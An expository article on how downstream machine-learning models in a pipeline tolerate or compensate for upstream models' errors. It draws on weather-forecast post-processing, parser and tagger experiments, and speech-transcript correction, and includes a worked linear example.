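# How machine-learning models compensate for the errors of earlier models

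## Chains of models and the mistakes passed along them

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the ones in the examples. Many products that look like a single AI system contain several models in a row, each working on the previous one's output. A system of models and other components that pass their outputs forward as inputs is called a pipeline. Some pipelines are long, such as Baidu's self-driving system Apollo, which contains 18 learned models (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021, *Feature Interactions on Steroids*).

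Models make mistakes, and in a pipeline one model's mistake becomes another model's input. A later model that learned from flawed input may adapt to the flaws. It may give the unreliable input less weight, so that a wrong value changes little (tolerance). It may apply a learned correction that cancels a recurring mistake (compensation). Or it may do without the input altogether, by ignoring it or by taking over the earlier model's work (bypass). Such adaptations can arise without anyone designing them, and they can make a system work better than its parts would suggest, until someone changes one of the parts. (The phrase "error compensation" also names an unrelated technique for compressing a neural network's weights, in which adjustments to some weights offset the rounding of others.)

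A spoken assistant can be built as a chain of models. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a chain in which a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The guide recommends this design to developers who want to inspect the text between stages or replace each component independently. It also describes single models that handle speech directly.

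*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example of a mistake passed along such a chain. A test question mentioned a mountie at a subway, and the right answer was Toronto. The recogniser wrote "Amante" for "mountie", and without the Canadian clue the language model answered New York. Many recognition errors do less damage. Billa ran the same language model behind a large and a small version of the recogniser Whisper on three tasks (sorting news stories, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions), and accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points lower with the small version. The speech was synthetic and free of noise, which probably made the small recogniser's results better than they would otherwise have been. The damage also depends on which word is wrong, since in judging sentiment one dropped "not" can reverse the meaning.

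Assistants that answer from documents are also chains of models, in a design usually called retrieval-augmented generation. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes the steps. Software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the user's question into a vector. A retriever then picks the chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's, and a language model receives the question and those chunks and writes the answer. If the retriever finds the wrong passages, the answering model works from the wrong evidence. Even when the passages are right, the answering model may ignore or misread them, as *RAG-TESTER* (2026) points out.

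In such a chain, the earlier model is called upstream and the later one downstream. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines the terms using a diagram in which arrows run from each model to the models that use its output, with no loops. One model is upstream of another if the arrows lead from the first to the second, directly or through other models. The terms are relative, so the language model in a spoken assistant is downstream of the speech recogniser and upstream of the speech synthesiser.

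### Why developers train the parts separately

In principle, one could train a whole chain at once, adjusting every model to improve the final output. The standard method for neural networks, backpropagation, starts from the error in the final output and works backwards, calculating how a small change in each internal number would change that error. This requires every step to be differentiable, which means roughly that small changes in its input produce smooth, calculable changes in its output. Chains often break this condition. A recogniser outputs words and a retriever either includes a passage or leaves it out, so neither output can change by a very small amount. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, survey the substitutes researchers have tried, including a second language model that writes comments on how each component should change. They note that the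 case for these text-based methods rests mainly on experiments and lacks a theory.

Wu and colleagues also list many organisational obstacles. Different teams build different models, and a cloud provider may own one that its customers cannot alter. Developers may update a model of users' preferences every few hours, which would be impractical for a large language model. If an upstream model serves thousands of downstream models, it is unclear how much weight its training should give to the errors of each.

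Outside suppliers also withdraw models on their own schedule. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how open-source applications moved off language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withdrawn, and estimated that 82% of the moves came after the supplier's shutdown date. That figure overstates the breakage, because two coders who read a sample of the changes classed only 40% of the late ones as repairs to a product in use.

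Kästner and colleagues argue that developers split a learned system into parts mainly to build in what they know about the problem and to reuse existing models. Programmers divide ordinary software because no one can hold all of it in mind, but a training procedure doesn't have that limit and can fit millions of parameters together. A team that buys a good recogniser doesn't have to train one, but its system inherits the recogniser's mistakes.

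### Kinds of error and kinds of training input

How much a downstream model can compensate for those mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of measurement, divides measurement error into systematic and random error. Systematic error stays constant over repeated measurements or varies predictably. Random error varies unpredictably, and its average over many measurements is generally taken to be zero. A known systematic error can be corrected. For example, someone who knows that a scale reads two kilograms heavy can subtract two kilograms from each reading.

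The same distinction applies to models. A speech recogniser makes random errors if it garbles a different word each time a lorry passes, and a systematic error if it writes "Amante" whenever a speaker says "mountie". A downstream model could learn to read "Amante" as "mountie". In a pipeline, an error is random to the downstream model if nothing in that model's input predicts it, even though many recognisers give the same output every time they process the same recording and so, strictly speaking, don't make random errors.

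Developers choose whether the downstream model's training data includes the upstream model's errors. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a system that grades arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. An upstream model *g* predicts clinical signs, such as bone spurs, from an X-ray *x*, and a downstream model *f* turns the signs into a grade. Training on true inputs fits *f* to pairs (*c*, *y*), where *c* is the signs as radiologists recorded them and *y* is the correct grade. Training on predicted inputs fits *f* to pairs (*g(x)*, *y*). In use, the system computes *f(g(x))* either way, since no radiologist is on hand to supply *c*.

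When a model trained only on true inputs is given an earlier model's predictions, its inputs contain errors that were absent in training. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, call this a train-test mismatch and say that training on predicted inputs avoids it. This works only to the extent that the earlier model makes the same kinds of errors on the training data as on new data.

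The mismatch made little difference in the tests that Koh and colleagues ran. On X-rays graded on a four-level scale, the root mean square error was 0.435 after training on true inputs and 0.418 after training on predicted ones, a gap within the variation between repeated training runs. On a second task, naming bird species from photographs, the error rates were 24.0% and 24.3%, so training on predicted inputs didn't help. The upstream bird model got only about 3% of the birds' attributes wrong, which may have left the downstream model little to adapt to. Training both bird models together reduced the error rate to 19.9%. But joint training can also cause the upstream model's outputs to drift away from their intended meanings, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

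Document assistants may have more to gain. In *Rethinking the Reranker*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that developers commonly train answering models on hand-picked, near-perfect evidence and then run them on whatever a retriever finds. In their tests, further training on questions paired with retrieved passages raised one model's average score on seven question sets from 26.9% to 31.8%. Part of that rise may come from the extra training in question answering, regardless of the passages used.

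Training on predicted inputs also makes the downstream model dependent on the particular upstream model that produced them. The training data pairs the upstream model's mistakes with the correct final answers, so training can fit the downstream model to those mistakes.

### What learned components lack

In a conventional program such a dependence would count as a defect, because a specification states which output is correct for each input. Kästner and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes taxes. One part works out a person's adjusted gross income, another works out the deductions, some of which depend on that income, and a last part writes the tax return. Each part has a right answer. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income part, since the deductions part correctly used the number it received. Repairing the income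 part cannot make the return as a whole less correct, though it may expose an existing bug that the first one had hidden.

No statement of this kind exists for a learned component. People turn to machine learning when they cannot write the rule down, and for many tasks they cannot even agree on the correct output for a single input. So developers judge a model by how often it succeeds on a set of examples. Depending on the task, 30% may be a good result and 99% only acceptable. If two models each succeed 95% of the time, developers still cannot calculate from those scores how often a chain of the two will succeed, because the second model was scored on one kind of input and the first may supply another.

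Kästner and colleagues admit that the contrast is one of degree, since most ordinary software has only informal specifications or no written ones. When a dispute arises, however, its programmers can in principle write a specification and then settle which part is at fault, which the developers of a speech recogniser cannot do.

The downstream model can adapt to earlier mistakes because it has no agreed statement of what its input should be, only examples of past inputs. Training that rewards correct final answers will favour any adjustment that offsets the usual mistakes. In discussing an image-captioning system, Kästner and colleagues remark in passing, without experimental evidence, that "some models may even learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs". This behaviour would be odd in conventional software. If the deductions part of the tax program added 500 dollars to offset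 a known slip in the income part, it would violate its own specification, even though the tax return came out right.

### Entanglement and correction cascades

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the underlying problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They called it entanglement and summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its input signals, so if the values of one input shift, retraining may change the weight on every other input too.

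Sculley and colleagues also described the correction cascade, a habit that makes matters worse. Suppose a company has a model for problem A and needs a solution to a slightly different problem, A′. The quick solution is to train a small second model to correct the first one's output. This works, and later someone builds a third model on top of the second for problem A″. Each correction now depends on the exact behaviour of the model beneath it. The result can be what they call an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

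Engineers build correction cascades on purpose, but the same paper describes a version that nobody intends. A model takes in a miscalibrated signal from another system, such as one whose values run too high, and training fits the model to those values. If the signal's owner then corrects the calibration without telling anyone, the model starts making errors. The owner may not know that the model exists, since another team can read the signal from a log file without telling them. Sculley and colleagues write from experience of running such systems and report no measurements, so the deadlock is better read as a warning about what can happen than as a finding about how often it does.

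### Three pairings of old and new models

In a made-up example, a courier company's upstream model predicts driving times that are always ten minutes too short. A downstream model, trained on those predictions, estimates when customers' parcels will arrive and has learned to add ten minutes. If someone then corrects the upstream model, the effect on customers depends on which versions of the two models run together, so one would have to measure the effect for each combination.

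| Pairing | Upstream model | Downstream model | Error in the courier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Old | Old | None: the two errors cancel |
| Frozen | New | Old | Ten minutes too late |
| Retrained | New | Trained anew on the new upstream model's output | None |

Comparing the matched pair with the frozen pair gives the immediate effect of the replacement, and comparing the matched pair with the retrained pair gives the effect once the downstream model has had the chance to adapt. Retraining does not always remove the harm as completely as it seems to in the courier case. Wu and colleagues use the term "self-defeating improvement" for an upstream improvement that leaves a downstream model worse even after retraining. If the courier company had trained its downstream model on true driving times, that model would never have learned to add ten minutes. Its customers would therefore have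 been misinformed from the start, and the upstream correction would have helped at once.

Developers can end up with a frozen pair without choosing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a supplier hosting a model can replace it without changing its endpoint, the address to which applications send their requests. The customer's code stays the same, but the old downstream model starts to receive the new model's output.

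## Tolerating random errors and correcting systematic ones

In the courier example the upstream error was purely systematic, so the downstream model could cancel it exactly. Most upstream models also make random errors, and training then produces two separate adjustments. A small calculation shows why improving the upstream model affects them differently.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has to estimate a quantity *x*, such as the number of degrees by which tomorrow's temperature will differ from normal. Over many days *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The upstream model reports

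*u* = *x* + 2 + *e*

The 2 is a systematic error, or bias, that adds two degrees to the report every day. The last term, *e*, is random error, or noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and is independent of *x*. The downstream model receives only *u* and estimates *x* with a linear rule, *a* + *bu*. Training chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and *x*.

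Replacing *u* by its definition gives the rule's error on a given day:

(*a* + 2*b*) + (*b* − 1)*x* + *be*

The first bracket is the same every day, and training removes it by setting *a* to −2*b*. Because *x* and *e* are independent and each has a variance of 1, the other two terms contribute (*b* − 1)² + *b*² to the mean squared error. Raising *b* towards 1 reduces the first square, because the rule follows real changes in temperature more closely, but increases the second, because the rule also follows the noise more closely. The sum is smallest at *b* = 0.5, which makes *a* = −1. The learned rule is therefore −1 + 0.5*u*, and its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

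The rule can be written as 0.5(*u* − 2). Subtracting 2 is compensation, because it cancels one particular error and would not cancel an error of a different sign or size. Halving the result is tolerance, because an upstream mistake of one degree in either direction then moves the final estimate by only half a degree. However, a real change of one degree also moves it by only half a degree. The rule averages the corrected report with the long-run average of *x*, which is 0 here, and the weight on the report depends on the noise. For noise of variance *s*², the same calculation gives a weight of 1/(1 + *s*²), so a variance of 3 would reduce the weight to 0.25, and without noise it would be 1.

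Now suppose that someone replaces the upstream model and leaves the rule alone, which makes a frozen pair. If the new model has a bias of *m* and noise of variance *s*², the mean squared error of the final estimate becomes

(*m* − 2)²/4 + 1/4 + *s*²/4

The first term is the error from a correction that no longer fits the bias. The second is the error from halving real changes in temperature, and the third is the error from the remaining noise. The table applies the formula to three improvements and gives all figures as mean squared errors.

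| Improvement to the upstream model | Upstream model's own error | Final error, rule frozen | Final error, rule retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (matched pair) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise removed | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bias removed | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

Removing the noise from the reports helps immediately, but only half as much as it could. The frozen rule still halves the reports to allow for noise that is no longer there, which leaves an error of 0.25 that retraining would eliminate.

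Removing the bias triples the final error, because the rule still subtracts 2 from reports that are no longer too high, making its estimates one degree too low on average. Retraining only brings the error back to 0.5, where it started, because the downstream model had already cancelled the bias. Yet removing the bias produces the largest improvement in the upstream model's own score, from 5 to 1. Removing the noise improves that score only from 5 to 4, but it is the only change in the table that can improve the final output. A team that ranks upstream improvements by the upstream score would therefore make the mistake of removing the bias instead of the noise.

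A flawless upstream model gives a final error of 1.25 with the frozen rule, two and a half times the error of the old pair. Ignoring the reports and always answering 0 would give a smaller error of 1, the variance of *x*.

The harm from a change in bias depends on the size of the change, not its direction. If the new upstream model had been four degrees too high instead of two, the final error would still have been 1.5, even though that model's own error would have been 17. Lower noise can offset some of this harm. If a new model has no noise, its bias can shift by up to one degree in either direction before the frozen pair does worse than the matched pair.

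These figures depend on a linear rule, independent noise and unlimited training data. If *x* and *e* both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, no curved rule can beat the linear one, but with other distributions one might. Independence matters more for the definitions. Suppose the upstream model instead exaggerates, so that *u* = 2*x* with no noise. The best rule halves the input and is exactly right. Its weight of 0.5 is the same as in the worked example, but here the halving is compensation, because it cancels an error that has a fixed relation to the truth. If someone corrects the exaggeration without changing the rule, the final error rises from 0 to 0.25. A low weight alone therefore does not establish tolerance, because the error it offsets may follow a pattern.

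### Perfect prognosis and model output statistics

Weather forecasters faced this choice long before machine-learning pipelines were common. A numerical weather prediction model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and uses physical equations to calculate its later states. Glahn, who helped build the first American systems, writes in *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (2020) that the early models forecast little more than the pressure pattern and winds of the upper air. In the mid-1960s, the grid points of the main US model were 381 km apart. Its forecasts did not include the next day's maximum temperature at a particular airport, so a statistical model downstream of the physical one had to derive it.

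Weather models have both random and systematic errors. Small errors in the starting measurements grow as the calculation proceeds, and they differ from day to day. Faults in the model itself are more likely to recur. *Dynamical Properties of MOS Forecasts* (Vannitsem, 2008) analyses these two sources separately in European temperature forecasts for Belgium.

Perfect prognosis is the older way to build the statistical model. Developers fit a rule that relates observed local weather to the observed state of the atmosphere, then apply it to the weather model's forecast as if that forecast were perfect. William Klein, the method's main advocate in the United States, tried the idea in 1948, before weather models were in daily use, by relating five-day winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the upper air. The rule predicted the correct rainfall class about two-thirds of the time from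 maps of observed conditions, but only about a quarter of the time from maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, which was worse than an official forecaster did. Klein concluded that the method would be valuable once the forecast maps improved.

Glahn took a different view in the 1960s, which was that the statistical rule should come from actual model forecasts. This is model output statistics, or MOS. In the notation of Marzban, Kalnay and Sandgathe, in *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*, slightly simplified, the two methods are:

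Perfect prognosis: fit *y* = *f*(*x*ₒ) + error, then forecast *f*(*x*ₘ)

MOS: fit *y* = *g*(*x*ₘ) + error, then forecast *g*(*x*ₘ)

Here *y* is the local weather, *x*ₒ is the observed state of the atmosphere and *x*ₘ is the weather model's forecast of that state. In use, both methods take *x*ₘ as input. They differ only in their training data, as did Koh and colleagues' arthritis graders, some of which learned from true signs and others from predicted ones.

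If *f* is a straight line with slope *b*, the average error of perfect prognosis is the weather model's bias, the average of *x*ₘ minus the average of *x*ₒ, multiplied by *b*. MOS has an average error of zero over the training data, because least-squares fitting chooses the constant term that makes the errors average out. Those data include the weather model's bias, so the constant allows for it.

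*Model Output Statistics (MOS)*, a set of teaching slides from the US weather service (Antolik, 2012), fits January maximum temperatures at one station to the forecast thickness of the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which increases as the air warms. In the fitted equation, the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit is −352 plus 0.3 times the thickness in metres. If a perfect-prognosis rule had the same slope and the weather model always made the layer ten metres too thick, the rule's forecasts would be three degrees too warm. A MOS equation fitted to the same model would have a constant three degrees lower, which would remove the error.

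The worked example also fits this scheme. The observed state and the quantity to forecast are both *x*, so perfect prognosis learns to pass *u* on unchanged, and its error always equals the upstream model's. That error starts at 5, compared with 0.5 for MOS, but falls to 4, then 1, then 0 as the upstream model improves, whereas the error of a frozen MOS rule ends at 1.25.

MOS corrects the weather model's bias and also tolerates its random errors. It usually has different equations for each lead time, the interval between the start of the calculation and the moment it predicts. As the weather model loses skill at longer lead times, the regression gives its output less weight. Antolik describes how the range of forecast probabilities then narrows towards the event's long-run frequency. If rain falls on a fifth of days and the weather model has no skill ten days ahead, MOS will forecast a probability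 of about 20% every time. Klein's perfect-prognosis system, by contrast, used the same equations at every lead time and so gave a two-day forecast as much weight as a one-day forecast. According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Model output statistics*, MOS forecasts allow to some extent for both the random and the systematic errors of the weather model.

Tolerating random errors also pulls a model's estimates towards the average, so it predicts extremes less often. In the worked example, the downstream estimates have a variance of 0.5, half that of the true value *x*. Dallavalle reports in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service* that early MOS wind forecasts predicted strong winds too rarely, and the pull towards the average is a likely reason. In 1975 the developers began to "inflate" the forecasts, raising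 those above the training average and lowering those below it. The system then predicted more strong winds, with only minor changes in its overall error. Inflating the estimates in the worked example until they vary as much as *x* does would raise the mean squared error from 0.5 to about 0.59.

### What each method needs

Marzban and colleagues conclude that, among linear rules, MOS does better than perfect prognosis on both bias and error variance. Their comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, which depends on how many past cases are available. Perfect prognosis can use every year of observations, but MOS can use only the years with archived output from the current weather model or a very similar one.

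The inventors of MOS knew from the start that they were fitting a rule to one particular bias, as in the worked example. They wrote in their 1968 paper, which Dallavalle quotes, that the method "builds in the biases and inaccuracies of the numerical model". They added that the model should change little while the training data accumulate and should still be essentially the same when the equations go into use.

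Marzban and colleagues also analyse a compromise that uses two rules in sequence. The first converts the weather model's output into the matching value from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a single fixed model. The second, fitted to some 50 years of reanalysis data, converts that value into local weather. This approach also has no average error. Its errors vary more than those of MOS, but the longer record makes its forecasts less uncertain. Only the first rule compensates for the weather model's errors, so developers would need to refit only that rule for a new weather model.

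The US weather service adopted a similar hybrid. Klein's perfect-prognosis equations used each temperature forecast as an input to the next. The developers later replaced those inputs with MOS temperatures, so the equations still made no corrections themselves, but part of their input had already been corrected. Glahn reports that this made the longer-range forecasts more accurate and less variable.

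### The switch of 1973

In March 1970, before the switch, the US weather service began feeding Klein's perfect-prognosis equations the output of a better weather model, without changing the equations. The temperature forecasts became about as accurate as those the service's central forecasters made by hand, and replaced the handmade forecasts within weeks. Glahn presents this as an advantage of perfect prognosis. But the better model may not account for all of the improvement, because the equations also began to receive temperature readings taken six hours later than before, and fresher readings should help any forecast.

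MOS fared worse with a change to the same weather model in October 1969. A new treatment of moisture made the model's output too dry, and because the developers had fitted the MOS equations to the earlier version, the rain probabilities became too low. In early December they introduced new equations that left out this model and relied on a smaller regional one. The new equations explained less of the variation in rainfall and produced a narrower range of probabilities, closer to the average. As in the worked example, a fixed correction becomes unreliable when the model's bias shifts, whether the model has become better or, as here, worse.

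Dallavalle writes that in tests between 1969 and 1971, MOS forecasts of maximum temperature were about as accurate as perfect-prognosis forecasts and less accurate than the official ones. By 1973, attempts to improve the perfect-prognosis system had failed and further experiments favoured MOS. In August of that year, the service replaced perfect prognosis with MOS.

Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004), in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, later traced the mean absolute error (the average size of the error, in degrees) of the service's central temperature forecasts for 80 stations from 1966 onwards. Forecasters prepared these by hand until the perfect-prognosis system took over in April 1970. Forecasts of maximum temperature clearly improved when MOS arrived, especially between October and March. Forecasts of minimum temperature seemed to improve between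 April and September, but Dallavalle and Dagostaro saw no similar gain in the colder half of the year.

The change in training data may not account for the whole gain, because the 1973 equations also drew on a second weather model, which tracked parcels of air, and on recent station observations. Klein's system had also used weather at places hundreds of miles from the station, while MOS used the forecast for the station itself. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes. However, a mismatch in the scoring may have hidden some of the benefit for minimum temperatures. The automatic forecasts covered a calendar day from midnight to midnight, while the observations used to score them covered roughly twelve hours (National Weather Service, 1986). On a winter day the lowest temperature may come just before midnight, so the two minimums can belong to different nights.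 When the service moved to true night-time minimums in the mid-1980s, the errors dropped more than they had in 1973.

The historical record therefore matches the direction the theory predicts, at least for maximum temperatures, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from compensation.

### Errors that are systematic only under some conditions

The errors described so far were either the same every day or unpredictable, but many real errors depend on conditions. A weather model may run too warm in winter and be accurate in summer, and a speech recogniser may fail mainly on one accent. The downstream model can compensate for such an error if its input contains information about the condition, such as the season or the accent, and otherwise tolerates it.

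One change to the worked example shows this. The upstream bias is now 4 in winter and 0 in summer, with half the cases in each season, so it still averages 2. The noise is unchanged. A downstream model that also receives the season can learn a separate correction for each. It predicts 0.5(*u* − 4) in winter and 0.5*u* in summer, and its mean squared error is 0.5, the same as when the bias was constant.

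A downstream model that doesn't receive the season as an input cannot do this. It can't predict when the bias will switch between 4 and 0, so the switching adds a variance of 4 to the noise. At best, it can subtract the average bias of 2 and cut the weight to one-sixth, which leaves an error of about 0.83. It mostly tolerates the same upstream fault that the model with the season compensates for.

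If someone now repairs the winter bias, the two models change places.

| Downstream rule | Before the repair | After, rule frozen | After, rule retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the season | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Does not receive the season | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

The extra information that made the matched pair more accurate also made it more fragile. After the repair, the better-informed rule still subtracts a winter bias that no longer exists, and its average error rises fivefold. In winter alone the error rises from 0.5 to 4.5, while summer forecasts are unchanged, so a test run in July would not reveal the problem. The other rule gives the upstream report so little weight that the repair doesn't change its score. Its winter estimates, which were a third of a degree too high on average, are now a third of a degree too low.

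The first MOS equations for maximum temperature had a conditional error of this sort. Each equation covered half a year and averaged over errors that varied within that period, so its forecasts were biased in particular months. According to Dallavalle, the developers removed most of this bias by adding the sine and cosine of the day of the year to the regression's candidate inputs. Together, these two numbers mark a date's position in the annual cycle. Some of the bias may have come from seasonal patterns in the local weather that the other inputs missed. If so, the date terms added information about the climate as well as correcting the weather model.

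The developers handled the weather model's systematic timing errors in a similar way. Shifting the average cannot correct a forecast that predicts the right weather too late, so for rain probabilities they let the regression choose among model forecasts for several different hours.

Correcting for each new condition requires enough past cases of it. The developers considered about 200 cases per station sufficient for separate wind equations. Low cloud ceilings were too rare for that, so they pooled data from many stations to fit one equation, which could correct only the errors those stations shared. By 1975 they had enough data to fit temperature equations for four seasons instead of two, and the forecasts improved again.

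The version of the weather model was the hardest condition to supply. Some bias remained in the early temperature forecasts even after the developers added the date, and they suspected that changes to the weather model during the training years were responsible. An equation fitted to several versions at once learns a correction for their average, which may not suit any of them. Because the 1969–70 version had a dry bias, the developers left that whole year out of the training data for the rain equations.

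## Experiments with parsers and speech correctors trained on flawed input

Language researchers have tested training on flawed input under more controlled conditions than those of the weather service's 1973 switch. Many of their experiments concern dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. In "The old dog sleeps", "the" and "old" depend on "dog", which depends on "sleeps" as its subject. The usual measure is the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which the parser correctly identifies both the word they depend on and the kind of link.

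For many years parsers took input from a part-of-speech tagger, an earlier model that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The labels help with ambiguous sentences. "They can fish" has one structure if "can" is an auxiliary and another if it is a main verb meaning "put in cans".

### Jackknifing

A parser learns from a treebank, a collection of sentences in which people have marked the correct tags and links. The tagger usually learns from the same treebank, and it makes far fewer mistakes on those sentences than on new ones. If a developer trains the parser on the tagger's predictions for the same sentences, the tags will be unrealistically accurate, and the parser will learn to rely on them too heavily.

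Jackknifing avoids this. The developer splits the treebank into, say, ten parts and tags each part with a tagger trained on the other nine. No tagger labels a sentence it was trained on, so the parser trains on realistic mistakes. The developer then trains a final tagger on all ten parts for use on new text. The mistakes in the parser's training data still don't exactly match the final tagger's, because each temporary tagger had a little less data and probably makes slightly more mistakes.

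In *An Empirical Comparison of Parsing Methods for Stanford Dependencies*, Kong and Smith (2014) trained a parser that takes another parser's links as input. They split the training data into three parts, which kept the second parser from learning from what they call a "cheating" parser, one that had already seen the answers.

### Parsers that hardly respond to better tags

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2020), in *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers*, measured how parsing changes with tagging accuracy in nine languages, including English, Chinese, Tamil and Wolof. They saved copies of each tagger during training to get taggers of different quality. They preferred this to randomly altering tags because a partly trained tagger learns the easy patterns first and fails systematically on the rest, as a real tagger would. The copies used in the parsing experiment had accuracies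 of about 60%, 70%, 80%, 86%, 91% and 93%, although only some languages reached the top levels.

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez trained two kinds of parser, one that scores all possible links and one that builds up the structure step by step. They trained some parsers on true tags and tested them on both true tags and the output of the various taggers. They trained others on one tagger's predictions and tested them with tags from that same tagger. A last group received no tags.

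The parsers trained on true tags scored higher as the test tags became more accurate, especially the step-by-step parser. The parsers trained on predicted tags scored almost the same whichever tagger they were paired with. Hardly any of these parsers beat the ones without tags, and the few that did were paired with the least accurate taggers and won by a small margin.

In four further treebanks, even taggers that were 97.5% to 98.3% accurate made little difference. Their predicted tags changed the labelled score by between −1.0 and +0.2 points compared with no tags. True tags helped more than the trend at lower accuracies would predict, which suggests that the last two or three percentage points of tagging accuracy matter most.

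The paper does not mention jackknifing, in which each part of the training data is tagged by a model trained on the other parts. If the taggers instead labelled their own training sentences, the parsers were trained on more accurate tags than they were tested on, and the gap would have widened the longer a tagger trained. This might explain why, in a companion experiment, parsing became slightly worse as the taggers improved.

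### Tolerance, or an input with little to add

The flat response may reflect tolerance of noisy tags, since training gives a noisy input less weight, as in the worked linear model. A parser would also give the tags little weight if it could work out the same information from the words.

Smith, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2018), in *An Investigation of the Interactions Between Pre-Trained Word Embeddings, Character Models*, give evidence for the second explanation. Their simplest parser represented each word only by a vector learned from the treebank, and it scored 67.7 on average across nine languages. Adding tags from a strong tagger raised this by 8.2 points, to 75.9. A better parser, which also used each word's letters and started from word vectors trained on much more text, scored 80.3 without tags. Adding the same tags raised its score by only 0.7 points, to 81.0. Spelling reveals much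 about word class (English words in "-ly" are often adverbs), so much of the tagger's information was redundant.

Tags from a weaker tagger did not help the better parser, which scored 80.2 with them even though it had been trained on jackknifed tags. The parser did better with the strong tagger's tags, although for that test Smith and colleagues had trained it on true tags, which did not expose it to tagging errors. True tags at test time raised the score to 83.8. Accurate tags therefore contain information that the better parser lacked, but the taggers could not supply most of it.

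Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021), in *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*, looked for that missing information in 11 languages. They first tested how much information about word classes parsers already contain. They froze a trained parser, replaced its output stage with a small network and briefly trained only that network to predict tags. In Finnish, the network got 92.2% of tags right, against 96.9% for a proper tagger. On average, it also made about 62% of the tagger's mistakes. So the tagger mostly supplied information that the parser could already derive, and often failed on the same words.

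They then trained parsers on different selections of tags, using the same selection in training and in testing.

| Tags given to the parser | Average labelled score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.52 |
| All predicted tags | 77.72 |
| Predicted tags, with the wrong ones hidden | 79.61 |
| True tags, only for words the tagger got wrong | 79.95 |
| All true tags | 81.79 |

The taggers were wrong on about 5% of words. True tags for those words alone raised the score by 2.4 points, while predicted tags for every word raised it by only 0.2. Many of the most common mistakes confused nouns, proper nouns and adjectives, and errors clustered on unfamiliar words and in unusual sentence structures. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the tagging errors most consistently linked to bad parses were adverbs (such as "more" or "worst") and proper nouns tagged as adjectives.

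The table also shows that training on wrong tags did not make the parsers fully tolerant of them, since hiding those tags raised the score by 1.9 points. Part of that gain may come from the hiding itself, because a missing tag marks a word as difficult. In practice, nobody knows in advance which tags are wrong, but a tagger could omit its low-confidence tags, as Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez suggest.

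The flat response is therefore better explained by the tags adding little information, though the parsers' tolerance of tagging errors may also play some part. A direct test of tolerance would involve changing the tags given to a parser trained on predicted tags and measuring how much its output changes. The 2020 study could not show this because it ran each of those parsers only with its own tagger.

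Kong and Smith came closer to such a test. The Berkeley parser normally assigns its own tags while parsing. When they gave it tags from the Stanford tagger instead, its labelled score on newspaper text fell from 91.0 to 89.9. The Stanford tags were probably just worse, rather than a problem only for a parser that had adapted to its own tags, because a different parser, TurboParser, also scored lower with Stanford tags (89.7) than with Berkeley tags (90.7). True tags raised the Berkeley parser's score to 92.1, though they should have lowered it if the parser had been compensating heavily for its own tagging mistakes.

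These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because newer parsers can do without a tagger. In *CAIT*, Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared parsers for conversations between children and adults. The best one processes words with RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and takes no part-of-speech tags as input. Its labelled score was 92.5. The toolkit still includes a tagger, but only separately, for researchers who want the tags.

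### Correctors that break correct words

Many models still take speech recognisers' transcripts as input, and some do slightly better when trained on transcripts that contain recognition errors. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) tested models that judge from transcripts whether two speakers are the same person. Models trained on a recogniser's transcripts did slightly better on that recogniser's output than models trained on human transcripts.

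A transcript corrector deals with upstream errors more directly, since its whole task is to undo them. It takes the speech recogniser's text, often a list of its best guesses, and writes a new transcript without changing the recogniser. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways to improve a recogniser without redesigning it and rates correction the least robust. The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken.

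In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a general language model the five best guesses of the speech recogniser Whisper and asked it for a corrected transcript, without training it for the task. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, correction raised the word error rate from 1.8% to 2.4%. On financial news, the rate rose from 4.9% to 5.8%, and 64% of the model's edits there made a correct word wrong. Many of these edits were fluent but unwanted, such as changing "home is" to "home's" or rewriting numbers in the model's usual style. On air-travel queries, where Whisper made more mistakes, the error rate fell from 7.9% to 6.3%.

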